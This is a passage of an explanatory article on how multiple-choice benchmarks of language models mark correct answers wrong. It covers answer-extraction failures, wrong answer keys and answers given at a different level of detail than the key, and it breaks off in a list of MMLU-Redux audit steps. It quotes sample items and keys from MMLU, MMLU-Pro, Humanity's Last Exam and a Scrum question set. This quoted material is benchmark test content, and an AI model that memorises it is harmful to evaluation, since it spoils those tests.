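# Wrong Answer Keys and Mismatched Levels of Detail in Multiple-Choice Tests of Language Models

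## What it means when a multiple-choice answer is marked wrong

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions that researchers use to measure a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give the model every question, compare its choices with an answer key, and report the percentage that match. The method is inexpensive, needs no human grader, and produces a single number for comparing models. But any faults in the questions or the key affect the score. A model can choose a correct answer and still lose the point, and nobody can detect this from the score alone.

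Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on this problem. MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), by Wang, Ma and colleagues, is a harder successor with 12,032 questions and up to ten options each. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it keeps only those questions from a larger set of 448 that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), by Phan, Gatti and colleagues, has 2,500 questions, of which 24% are multiple-choice with five or more options and the rest require a short exact answer. A second language model judges the responses.

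The best models now exceed 90% on GPQA Diamond, as Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. At that level, so few answers are marked wrong that the reason for each one matters.

### From prompt to score

Hendrycks and colleagues print a sample question that asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The question text is the stem. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The key, the option the benchmark counts as correct, is B, because the list includes both ends and so has 100 − 25 + 1 = 76 numbers. The other three options are distractors, and 75 is a good one because you get it if you subtract and forget to add one. The stem, options and key together make up an item.

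The original MMLU procedure builds a prompt that starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions on the subject. Up to five other questions with their answers come next, followed by the item's stem and options, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The scoring script takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's choice. The model gets the point if that choice is B, the keyed answer.

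Under this procedure the model never writes out its reasoning. Most evaluations now let it do so, because this helps on hard questions. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro when it answered directly and 72.6% when it reasoned in writing first. But when the model writes out its reasoning, a script must find its chosen letter in the text. Wang and colleagues' script searches for the phrase "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random.

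Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, write the whole procedure as a formula. A benchmark has N items. For item i the model produces a text tᵢ, an extraction rule s turns that text into a letter, and the key is aᵢ. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[s(t_i) = a_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two letters are the same and 0 if they differ. A model whose letters match the key on 83 of 100 items scores 83%.

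Scoring only counts the answers whose letter matches the key. The share that match is the observed accuracy, but people want to know the true accuracy, which is the share that are in fact correct. The two are the same only if the script has read the model's choices properly and every item is sound. An item is sound if it has exactly one option that a competent expert could justify from the item as written, and the key names that option. Benchmark builders do try to make every item sound. Phan and colleagues, for example, required precise, unambiguous questions and had people with graduate degrees review them. But anyone who treats observed accuracy as true accuracy is assuming that thousands of separate items are all sound, and Wang and colleagues found unanswerable and wrongly keyed questions when they reviewed MMLU.

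### What the mark can stand for

If the item is sound and the script has read the response correctly, a wrong mark means the model made an error. It may have reasoned badly, as when it answers 75 to the list question, or it may lack a fact. For example, a model that doesn't know Astana replaced Almaty as the capital of Kazakhstan in 1997 might pick Almaty, and more careful reasoning would not correct the error.

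One direct way to separate faulty reasoning from missing knowledge is to give the model the fact and ask again. Epstein (2026) did this in *AusClinBench* with 28 models and a set of questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises and on what conditions. Each model answered each question once unaided and once with the governing rule in the prompt. In 791 cases, the model failed at least once. In 684 of these, it was wrong unaided and right with the rule, which suggests missing knowledge. In another 81, it was wrong both times, which suggests faulty reasoning, although correct answers that the scorer cannot recognise also fall into this group. In the remaining 26, it was right unaided and wrong with the rule. These proportions may not carry over to multiple-choice tests, since most of the answers were numbers or yes/no fields, and some of the supplied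 rules contained the answer word for word.

If the model answers the list question with "There are 76 numbers" and stops, a script that searches for a letter finds none. This is a grader error, because the item is sound and the answer is correct.

Other wrong marks come from a data error, which is a fault in the item itself. For example, an item might ask for the chemical symbol of potassium and offer P, K, Po and Pt, with P entered as the key by mistake. P is the symbol for phosphorus, so the item has a wrong key, and every model that correctly answers K loses the point.

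Suppose the question is "What is a dolphin?" and the options are fish, mammal, toothed whale and reptile. If the key is "toothed whale" and the model picks "mammal", the model is marked wrong even though both answers are true. This is called a granularity mismatch, because the two answers differ in their level of detail. Whether the model deserves the point depends on whether the stem indicated how specific the answer should be.

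Other items leave out information needed to answer them, and examples are easy to find in medicine. A practising physician read samples of well-known question sets for *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks by Warner, Grandhi and colleagues. One question depended on a photograph of a patient's nails and another on a heart tracing, but neither image was included. A third asked for the concentration of the eye drug tropicamide and offered 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, without stating the units or what the drug would be used for. Nobody can tell from these items alone whether a model's answer is correct, so neither a right nor a wrong mark is informative.

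A correct answer that is marked wrong is a spurious error. A wrong key also creates spurious successes, which are wrong answers marked correct. If the key gives P as the symbol for potassium, for example, a model that answers P gets the point. Epstein found a real item that produced both. It asks for the minimum time an Aboriginal teenager should stay on preventive treatment after one episode of acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. The key, from a 2017 review, was ten years or until age 21, but the Australian guideline had cut the ten years to five in 2020. Of the 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and were marked wrong, while 8 gave the outdated one and got the point. Spurious successes are harder to catch, because an auditor who reads only the answers marked wrong never sees them.

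Wang and colleagues had experts review 120 randomly chosen GPT-4o answers that were marked wrong on MMLU-Pro. They attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Errors in the benchmark's own annotation accounted for 2% and failures of answer extraction for 1%, or three or four cases in all. These low figures are only partly reassuring, because GPT-4o missed more than a quarter of the questions and so made many genuine errors. A model near the top of the scale makes far fewer, so annotation and extraction errors can make up a larger share of its wrong marks.

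### When the script misreads the answer

Grader errors are the easiest to study, because anyone can read a response and see which option it chose. Molfese and colleagues had four people do this for 1,000 responses from eight small models to questions from MMLU-Redux, a re-checked subset of MMLU, and compared their readings with the results of automatic methods. One method takes the model's most probable answer letter, as in the original MMLU procedure. Another searches the response for 18 text patterns. A third uses xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers from other models' responses. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readers as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement.

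| Method | Prompt fixes the answer format | Prompt leaves the format open | Prompt asks for reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter | 94.1 | 74.7 | not applicable |
| Text patterns | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| xFinder (larger version) | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| Human readers with each other | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

When a model must answer in a fixed format, text patterns identify its chosen answer nearly as well as people do. They are less reliable when the model can write freely, which is also when it tends to do best on science and mathematics questions.

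The patterns mostly fail by finding no answer, which lowers the model's score. xFinder can instead give the model points it didn't earn, by reporting an answer when the response contains no valid one. In one response, the model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which was option A, but ended with "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers recorded such responses as having no valid answer, whereas xFinder tended to report a letter. The larger xFinder flagged 1.9% of 1,000 responses that the researchers had deliberately made contradictory in this way. It also answered questions itself, returning a letter for up to 59% of MMLU-Redux texts that settled on no option. With the prompt that produced the 59% figure, about two thirds of those letters matched the key.

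All eight models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, and the researchers only supposed that larger models would behave the same way. Later work partly supports this. In preliminary runs for *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues saw models lose points for correct choices because of formatting. Small and medically tuned models were affected most, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. *The Format Tax* (2026), however, judged automatic extraction reliable for GPQA because the answers are letters, but found that extraction kept missing correct answers to open mathematics problems.

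*Medmarks* addresses this with a more forgiving script. The script strips leftover reasoning text and standardizes capitalization, punctuation and spacing. It then looks for a bare letter, then for a letter at the start of the response, then for one near a phrase such as "the answer is". If it finds none of these, it searches the end of the response for a letter, skipping negations such as "not C", and finally checks the first and last sentences for the exact wording of the correct option. It still misses a correct answer in the middle of a paragraph, and it marks a response wrong if it gives the wrong letter followed by the right text. Molfese and colleagues found an example of the latter, "Answer: C. bank" when "bank" was option B, and told the people reading the responses to treat such a response as invalid. Whether this is a grader error or the model's mistake depends on whether the test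 is meant to include matching letters to options.

Answer extraction and formatting can distort scores much more outside multiple choice. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same set of numeric answers with three extraction rules and got 1,159, 1,192 and 720 correct. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistics puzzles, cleaning up the answers' format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

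Grader errors can also affect one side of a comparison more than the other. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint would make a model answer incorrectly. In one run, the grading script marked 154 of 400 answers correct without the hint and none of 400 with it. Every response marked wrong had the correct answer followed by a citation marker, which the prompt had asked for but the script treated as part of the answer. The model happened to add the marker more often when the hint was present. Once the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 responses were graded correct.

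Offering a list of options removes much of the risk that a right answer is marked wrong because of its wording. Epstein noticed that many answers in the "wrong both times" group were right but worded differently from the key, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". When nine of the free-text questions were changed to multiple choice and every model answered them again, the group shrank from 168 cases to 77. Some of that drop may be because recognising an answer is easier than producing one.

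For tests that ask for a letter, researchers should be able to fix most grader errors by using a script that accepts varied answer formats and reading some of the responses marked wrong. They can rescore stored responses without running the model again. But even a perfect script will mark K wrong as the symbol for potassium if the answer key lists P, and will mark "mammal" wrong for a dolphin if the listed answer is more or less specific.

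## Correct answers given at a different level of detail than the key

When a model loses the point for calling a dolphin a mammal, any fault lies in the question's stem and answer options.

### When one answer is finer than another

One answer is finer than another if, as an answer to the question, it implies the other. If the actress Fiona Lewis was born in Westcliff-on-Sea, then she was born in Essex, and if she was born in Essex, she was born in England. The implication only runs one way, so "Westcliff-on-Sea" is the finest of the three answers and "England" the coarsest. Several relations produce such an ordering:

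| Relation | Question | Finer answer | Coarser answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and subkind | What is a dolphin? | toothed whale | mammal |
| Place | Where is the Guildhall School of Music and Drama? | the Barbican | London |
| Date | When was Barack Obama born? | August 4, 1961 | 1961 |
| Part and whole | Where does it hurt? | thumb | hand |
| Numerical precision | How long is the rod, in centimetres? | 24.8 | 25 |

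Whether one answer is finer than another depends on the question as well as the answers. "Thumb" is a finer answer than "hand" when the question is where a patient has pain, but not when it is what a surgeon removed, because removing a thumb is not removing a hand. The order can even reverse: if the question is where a person has never been, "France" is finer than "Paris", because someone who has never visited France has never visited Paris.

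It can be hard to tell whether two numerical answers agree. A rod of 24.8 cm is 25 cm long to the nearest centimetre, so the two answers agree if 25 is rounded and contradict each other if it is exact. The digits alone don't show which is meant, so careful question writers state the precision required.

Many pairs of true answers can't be ranked by level of detail. Alistair MacLean, who wrote *The Golden Gate*, was a Scot and a novelist. Neither fact implies the other, although "a Scottish novelist" implies both. People also disagree about which answer is more detailed. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, had two annotators compare the level of detail in 200 pairs of model answers. They initially agreed on 68% of the pairs and, after discussing the rest, classed 10.5% of all pairs as not comparable.

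Extra information can also make one answer imply another. In *Granuscore*, Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) call this specificity and treat it as a separate property. "The skateboarder won the competition and set a new record" gives more information than "The skateboarder won the competition", but it refers to the person at the same level of detail. The distinction hardly matters for a multiple-choice item, because if those two sentences were options and the longer one were true, the shorter one would be true too.

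### How two true options end up in one item

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, describe the format in a way that makes the problem easy to see. A question $Q$ has a set of correct answers $\mathcal{A}_Q$, and for most questions of interest the set is large. A multiple-choice item shows one member of the set, $a$, together with distractors $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and it works only if

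$$a \in \mathcal{A}_Q \quad\text{and}\quad w_i \notin \mathcal{A}_Q \ \text{ for every } i.$$

If "toothed whale" is a correct answer to the dolphin question, then "mammal" and "animal" are also correct unless the stem rules them out. If it doesn't, an item that uses either as a distractor has more than one correct option.

In the simplest case, a question writer lists a category and one of its members as options without noticing that both are correct. A writer who starts from the key and needs a tempting distractor may also choose a slightly broader or narrower version of the key because it is so close. But that option can tempt people who fully know the answer, when a distractor should tempt only those who partly know it. Language models asked to supply extra distractors sometimes write correct options too.

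Other items have this problem because their answer options come from a taxonomy, where one label can include another. For example, a list of labels might contain both "mushroom" and "agaric", a mushroom with gills under its cap. A script that draws distractors at random from the list will sometimes put both labels in the same item. Lists of diseases and occupations also contain such overlapping labels.

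A mismatch can arise even without nested options, when the model works out a correct answer that no option states. For example, it might calculate a length of 24.8 cm when the options are 22, 24, 25 and 27. The model then has to guess whether the question writer rounded to the nearest centimetre or dropped the decimal. If the writer dropped it, the key is 24, and a model that calculated correctly and chose 25 is marked wrong.

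Answer options usually show how detailed an answer should be. If all four are years, for example, the day isn't needed. Removing the options often removes this information. For a human-graded sample of models' free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions, Chandak and colleagues had to select questions specific enough to lead to the keyed answer without the options. Options can also let a model score by using a less detailed fact than the keyed answer. If the alternatives to Westcliff-on-Sea are Lyon, Oslo and Turin, knowing only that Fiona Lewis was born in England is enough to get the point.

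So rates of mismatch from open-ended tests, where most of the measurements come from, shouldn't be read as rates for multiple choice.

### One item with four stems

For example, a question might describe a 58-year-old woman with three days of fever and cough, whose chest X-ray shows an area of lung filled with fluid, and ask for the most likely diagnosis. The options are (A) pneumonia, (B) bacterial pneumonia, (C) pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and (D) asthma. The key is B, and the model answers A.

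If the woman has bacterial pneumonia, she has pneumonia, so both options are true. The words "most likely" make things worse for the key, because every case of bacterial pneumonia is also a case of pneumonia:

$$P(\text{pneumonia}) = P(\text{bacterial pneumonia}) + P(\text{pneumonia with another cause})$$

The broad option can therefore never be less likely than the narrow one. If the findings make pneumonia 90% likely and bacterial pneumonia 70% likely, A is literally the most likely diagnosis. The writer probably wanted the diagnosis that a doctor would act on, and a doctor could well defend B, since bacteria are a common cause of these findings. But an expert could justify either option from the item as written, so the item is unsound.

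Changing the stem changes which options are defensible:

| What follows the symptoms and the X-ray | Defensible options |
|---|---|
| "What is the most likely diagnosis?" | A and B |
| "No test has identified the cause. Which diagnosis do the findings establish?" | A |
| "Blood cultures grow pneumococcus, a bacterium. What is the diagnosis?" | A and B |
| "Blood cultures grow pneumococcus, a bacterium. What is the most specific diagnosis that the findings support?" | B |

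A model that answers "pneumonia" to the last stem has made a real error, because the stem requires detail that the findings supply. Answering "bacterial pneumonia" to the second stem is also a real error, since it goes beyond the evidence. The third stem is harder to judge. Most experienced test-takers would choose B, even though A is true and nothing in the wording excludes it.

### The convention of choosing the most specific true option

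People who choose the most specific of several true options are following an unwritten rule. The rule makes sense in ordinary conversation, where people expect an answer to be useful as well as true. For example, "Earth" is a true answer to where Fiona Lewis was born, but Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, class it as trivial because you could give it without knowing who the question is about.

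Another reasonable rule leads to the opposite choice. Most multiple-choice tests are supposed to have exactly one correct option. If this one does, "bacterial pneumonia" cannot be the answer, because if it were true, "pneumonia" would be true as well. A test-taker could eliminate B this way without knowing any medicine. A model that picks A gets the same mark whether it applied the one-correct-option rule, read "most likely" literally, or failed to identify the cause as bacterial.

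The convention also doesn't help when two true options apply and neither is more specific than the other, like "a Scot" and "a novelist". In practice, it has to mean the most specific option that the findings support, and someone has to decide how strong the support must be. If "bacterial pneumonia" is 70% likely, experts could reasonably disagree about whether the findings support it.

When the stem does ask for detail, a coarse answer can reasonably be marked wrong. The detail may matter in practice. For example, a doctor needs to know that a pneumonia is bacterial to know that antibiotics should help. Coarse answers are also easier to guess. Yona and colleagues point out that someone could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, but would be much less likely to guess the right city. Giving full credit for the country would then partly reward guessing.

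When the stem doesn't ask for detail, marking a less detailed answer wrong penalises the model for leaving out something nobody requested. It can also give a careful answer the same mark as a false one. In December 2023, Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. The replies included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. Every full date was wrong, though the year was right. The answer "1958" would have been correct, but a grader with only the full date as its key would have marked it wrong too.

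The case for leniency is strongest when the question doesn't specify a level of detail and the less specific answer still shows real knowledge. A multiple-choice mark can't confirm that knowledge. A model may choose "pneumonia" because it is unsure of the cause and the general answer is safer, or because it knows the cause but reads the question literally.

### Evidence from open-ended questions

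Yona and colleagues made the most direct measurement of answers that are correct but less specific than the key. They took 12,452 short factual questions, each with a single keyed answer, and used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find descriptions of the people, places or things involved. They then had PaLM 2-L, a Google model, write a list of correct answers for each question, ordered from most to least specific. Most questions had three levels of answer. When they checked 124 of the questions by hand, every generated answer was factually correct, but answers were uninformative in 6% of cases and out of order in 9%.

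The result for each question is an ordered list of sets, $\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \{\mathcal{A}_1, \dots, \mathcal{A}_\ell\}$. For the location of the Guildhall School, $\mathcal{A}_1$ contains "Barbican Centre" and "The Barbican", $\mathcal{A}_2$ could contain "London" and $\mathcal{A}_3$ "UK". A script compares the model's answer with each set, starting from the finest, and records the position $i^*$ of the first match. The answer then gets two scores:

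$$\text{accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any set matches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{informativeness} = \begin{cases} e^{-\lambda (i^* - 1)} & \text{if any set matches} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly an answer's informativeness falls as the answer becomes less specific. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "The Barbican" scores 1 for informativeness, "London" scores 0.61 and "UK" scores 0.37, though all three count as accurate.

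When PaLM 2-L gave its most probable answer, 49.5% of its answers matched the finest level of detail, 5.6% matched only a coarser level and 44.9% matched no level. A conventional key would have marked the last two groups wrong, so about one in nine of the answers marked wrong would have been true. The share was fairly low because the model usually gave a detailed answer even when it got the details wrong.

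Yona and colleagues then sampled several responses to each question and had a language model state what they had in common, so that three dates in 1958 would become "1958". With this method, 16% to 20% of answers were correct only at a coarser level. A model with the same knowledge can therefore produce few mismatches or many, depending on whether its answers include uncertain details. The models tested are old, so these percentages are not a good estimate for current ones.

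Scoring answers by their similarity to the key, a common shortcut, did not distinguish coarse but correct answers from wrong ones. On one such measure, BLEURT, the average score was 0.83 for answers that matched the finest level of detail, 0.28 for answers that were correct only at a coarser level, and 0.26 for wrong answers.

Ellinger and Groh tested newer models and tried to train them to give only as much detail as they could support. Their main questions asked when and where prominent people were born and died. Ministral 3 3B, a small model, answered 38.36% of the date questions correctly. When the researchers cut its more precise answers back to the year, its accuracy rose to 74.53%.

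That 36-point gain mostly reflects partial knowledge in wrong answers, rather than correct answers that were marked wrong. In a granularity mismatch, the model's answer and the key must both be true, and "March 22, 1958" is false if the person was born in December of that year. Some true answers may still have lost points because they were more detailed than the key. Ellinger and Groh counted all such answers as wrong because they could not verify the extra detail, so a correct full date would fail wherever Wikidata recorded only the year.

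For training, they sampled 20 responses to each question and found the most precise value on which at least 16 agreed. They trained the model to give that value, or to say it didn't know if the responses had nothing in common. They used agreement as a measure of confidence, but a model can repeat the same mistake 16 times. After training, accuracy on dates rose for all four models, reaching 69.50% for Ministral. Results on places were mixed, and Ministral's accuracy fell from 44.09% to 31.89%.

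Accuracy alone would favour a model that always answered with a century, so Ellinger and Groh also scored how far each answer narrowed things down. A correct answer at level $\ell$ earns

$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}} / \Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}} / \Omega^{\star}\right)}$$

where $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is the uncertainty before the answer, $\Omega(\ell)$ is what remains after it and $\Omega^{\star}$ is what remains at the finest level. For dates, they set the starting uncertainty at 1,000 years and the finest level at one day. A correct year then earns log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A wrong answer costs a full point and declining to answer scores zero. By this measure the trained Ministral averaged 0.30, twice the 0.15 it got when the researchers simply cut its answers to the year. The simple cut was slightly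 more accurate, but it threw away the exact dates that the model did know.

Models trained this way would presumably tend to choose the broader of two nested options when unsure. This is a guess, because Ellinger and Groh studied only written answers. If it is right, training a model to be careful about detail could lower its score on items where the narrower option is the keyed answer.

Some graders have a separate class for answers at the wrong level. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to a range of models and had another language model sort the answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. "Partially correct" is for accurate answers that are "not at the correct level of detail". One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The key is 24.8, and an answer of 25 counts as partially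 correct. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of answers in the four classes, in the order just given, the benchmark's main score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

A partially correct answer thus earns nothing and costs nothing, just like declining to answer.

The instructions to the grading model show how hard it is to grade differences in detail consistently. If the key is "100 million", an answer of "100.2 million" is correct. If the key is 28, in millions of dollars, an answer of "28.1 million" is only partially correct because it gives more detail than required. Both answers add one decimal place to a company's yearly earnings. In another example, the question asks for a software version in three parts, and the key is 1.5.0. The grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, although the accompanying explanation calls it "correct but incomplete". Jackson and colleagues report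 no rate for the partially correct class, so the benchmark does not show how common these answers are.

Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues scored the level of detail in a text from 0 to 100, with lower scores for finer detail. They used a language model trained to place general concepts near the centre of a mathematical space and narrow ones further out. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82. They applied the measure to six models' answers to 16,689 open-ended questions and calculated the granularity gap, which is the score of the model's answer minus the score of the key. The gap was larger when the model failed. Used alone to predict failure, the gap achieved an AUC of 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen failed response would have a larger gap than a randomly chosen successful one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

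This is weak evidence that mismatches cause wrong marks. The models' answers were almost equally detailed when they were right (averaging 69.6) and when they were wrong (66.0). The keys differed much more, averaging 59.4 for questions the models got right and 45.8 for those they got wrong. Most of the extra gap on wrong answers therefore came from finer keys, and questions with finer keys may be harder. The measure also doesn't show whether a coarse answer is true.

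### Evidence from image labels

Image recognition has a closer parallel to nested options. ImageNet labels each of its photographs with one of 1,000 categories, so classifying a photograph is rather like answering an item with 1,000 options. Some of those categories contain others. A photograph labelled "mushroom" may show an agaric, which is also a category, and one labelled "garden spider" may show a black and gold garden spider, which is another. A model that correctly chooses the narrower category for such a photograph is marked wrong.

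Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, used two strong image models to find suspect labels and had people check 1,000 of the flagged photographs. One of their error types includes both labels that are broader or narrower than the true category and ordinary wrong labels that confuse neighbouring categories, such as a water bottle labelled as a water jug.

Hao and colleagues sensibly told annotators to record both the label and the model's answer as correct when they correctly describe the same object at different levels of detail. But the same response also covers photographs with several objects, where the label names one object and the model names another. Hao and colleagues do not separately count labels at the wrong level, so their audit confirms that the problem exists but does not measure how common it is.

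### How common it is in multiple-choice tests

There are very few direct counts of nested options in multiple-choice benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), which audited up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, along with revised versions of some of them. It used language models to judge every item against 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions, including that an item should have a single correct answer. The models found more than one correct answer in 18% of items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and in 4% of items in GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version. They also found correct answers among the distractors in 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items.

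An item can also break this rule when two options mean the same thing at the same level of detail, as "zero" and "does not change" do in one MMLU-Pro item. Balepur and colleagues don't separate these cases from nested options. The judges also make mistakes. Across all 19 rules, the best single judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of the labels, while a judge that never reported a fault would have agreed on 74%. The percentages of flagged items are a sign that items with several true options are not rare, but they don't show how many of those items are granularity mismatches, which could be a large or a small part of the total.

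Individual cases need checking too, because an item can look like a mismatch without being one. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, gave 993 practice questions to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2. Scrum is a method for organising a software team's work into short periods called Sprints. The Product Backlog lists everything the product might need, and a Sprint Backlog contains the work chosen for one Sprint and a plan for doing it. Question 61 asks where a team registers the most impactful improvements it identifies in a Sprint Retrospective, the meeting where it reviews how it works. The key is "Product Backlog", but all three models chose "Next Sprint Backlog".

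At first, the models' answer, the Sprint Backlog, looks like a narrower version of the key, the Product Backlog. According to the official Scrum Guide, the Product Backlog is the only source of the team's work. If everything in a Sprint Backlog comes from there, then an improvement added to the next Sprint Backlog must have been in the Product Backlog too, so both answers are true and the models' answer is more specific.

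However, the guide's section on the Retrospective includes this sentence about the improvements: "They may even be added to the Sprint Backlog for the next Sprint." This most naturally means that a team can put an improvement into the Sprint Backlog without listing it in the Product Backlog first. On that reading, the models' answer doesn't imply the key, and the options are two different places. Vilar and colleagues similarly describe the item as a conflict between a general rule and a specific exception, but a more general rule doesn't make its answer a coarser version of the other. The key is also defensible, since "may" only means that a team is allowed to use the Sprint Backlog. The item therefore has two defensible options, which is a data error and probably not a granularity mismatch.

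Question 556 comes closer to real nesting. It requires the best two answers on when a team should refine Product Backlog items, meaning break them down and add detail. The key is "During Sprint Planning events" and "Throughout the Sprints". The models consistently chose "Throughout the Sprints" and "During the Sprint, if they have not been refined in the previous Sprints". Vilar and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty with options that combine a true statement and a false condition. Their explanation is fair if "if" means "only if", because refinement should continue in any case. Otherwise, both narrower options follow from the broad one, because a team that refines items throughout every Sprint also refines them during Sprint Planning, which is part of the Sprint, and refines any that earlier Sprints missed. The stem gives no reason why only one of the narrower options earns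 the point.

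## Wrong answer keys: how they arise and how common they are

An expert could defend the keys to both Scrum questions, but other keys are wrong. Two large audits have looked for such errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-checked 5,700 MMLU questions and searched for the original source of each. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Together, the audits found several ways for a key to become wrong.

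### How a key becomes wrong

Many of MMLU's wrong keys probably began as copying mistakes. Students collected the questions from free online sources, so the original website can have the right answer while MMLU has the wrong one. One virology question asks for the name of a virus like influenza that appears suddenly and spreads around the world. "Pandemic" is one of the options, but a different one is marked correct. Most of the virology questions come from a textbook's student website. Gema and colleagues suspect that mistakes were made in extracting them, because many of the questions with wrong keys are as easy as this one.

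Copying can damage the options too. When a college chemistry question ran over several lines, part of the question sometimes became option A and the original option D disappeared. If the key's letter stays the same while the options move down one place, the key marks the wrong option as correct. Other chemistry questions had five options in the original exam, and the correct one was lost when the options were cut to four. In a psychology question, 0.12 became 0.42, which left no correct option.

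Copying a question accurately also copies any mistakes its writer made. The answer key for one formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although both mean that F and L are true and C is false. The error was already on the website the question came from.

Contributors wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam themselves, so their own mistakes matter more there. One question describes a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and asks where the damage is. The contributor's answer was the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem. Zhai and colleagues changed it to the midbrain, which contains the cells the nerve grows from.

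Another of their corrections is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a technique for making language models faster, a draft model proposes the next piece of text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The probability of accepting a piece $t$ is

$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right)$$

The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the two probabilities are then equal. The question's author had answered "less than 1" because the two roles use different calculation routines on the GPU, which give slightly different numbers. The original key is wrong if the question is about the algorithm, but not if it is about what an engineer would see when running it.

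A key can also be right at first and become wrong later. The rheumatic fever question that Epstein found went out of date when Australia changed its guideline. MMLU has a question that asks how many states are likely to have nuclear weapons "right now" but gives no date. It also has an astronomy question whose correct answer is no longer among the options. Adding a date avoids the problem, as in an MMLU question about informal carers that specifies "as of 2020".

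Some keys are right only under a convention that the question doesn't state. In algebra, a ring is a set whose elements you can add, subtract and multiply. Most modern textbooks also require it to contain an element that works like the number 1. The even integers are a ring under the looser definition but not the modern one. Some of MMLU's algebra keys assume the looser definition, so a model that applies the modern one can be marked wrong. MMLU's law and accounting questions also assume American rules, usually without mentioning the country.

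Rounding is another unstated convention. The key to one accounting question is $242,000, but the calculation gives $241,843. Gema and colleagues describe this as a copying error that lost digits. The key could equally have been rounded to the nearest thousand, as with the rod that is 24.8 or 25 cm long. Most test-takers would choose it without hesitation.

Questions taken out of longer exams often lose their context. One item in MMLU's logical fallacies section consists only of an argument: all spoiled things are inedible, Timothy is spoiled, so Timothy is inedible. The original page told students to choose the fallacy that best describes each passage, but MMLU left this instruction out. An econometrics question refers to a missing "equation 16". A model can sometimes find the key without the context, since a list of fallacies as options would make the missing instruction in the Timothy question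 easy to guess. But when the missing part determines the answer, nobody can tell whether the key is right.

Finally, new benchmarks inherit errors from the older ones they reuse. MMLU-Pro took many of its questions from MMLU, and Gema and colleagues report that some of the old errors remain, even though Wang and colleagues re-checked part of the data. Image benchmarks built from ImageNet can likewise inherit errors in its labels. Errors can also spread within a benchmark. Questions from one sports biochemistry textbook appear in both MMLU's college medicine and clinical knowledge sections, so a model could lose two points because of one wrong key.

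### MMLU-Redux: 100 questions from each subject

Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and called the resulting set MMLU-Redux. Fourteen of the researchers did the checking themselves. For each question, they searched online for an exact copy and looked at the answer given there, but used their own judgement about whether to accept it. If they found no copy, they looked for evidence in textbooks, government websites and similar sources. They then worked through four steps:

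1. Is the question clear, and does it contain enough information? If not, the fault is an unclear question.
2. Are the options clear, distinct and relevant? If not, the fault is unclear options.
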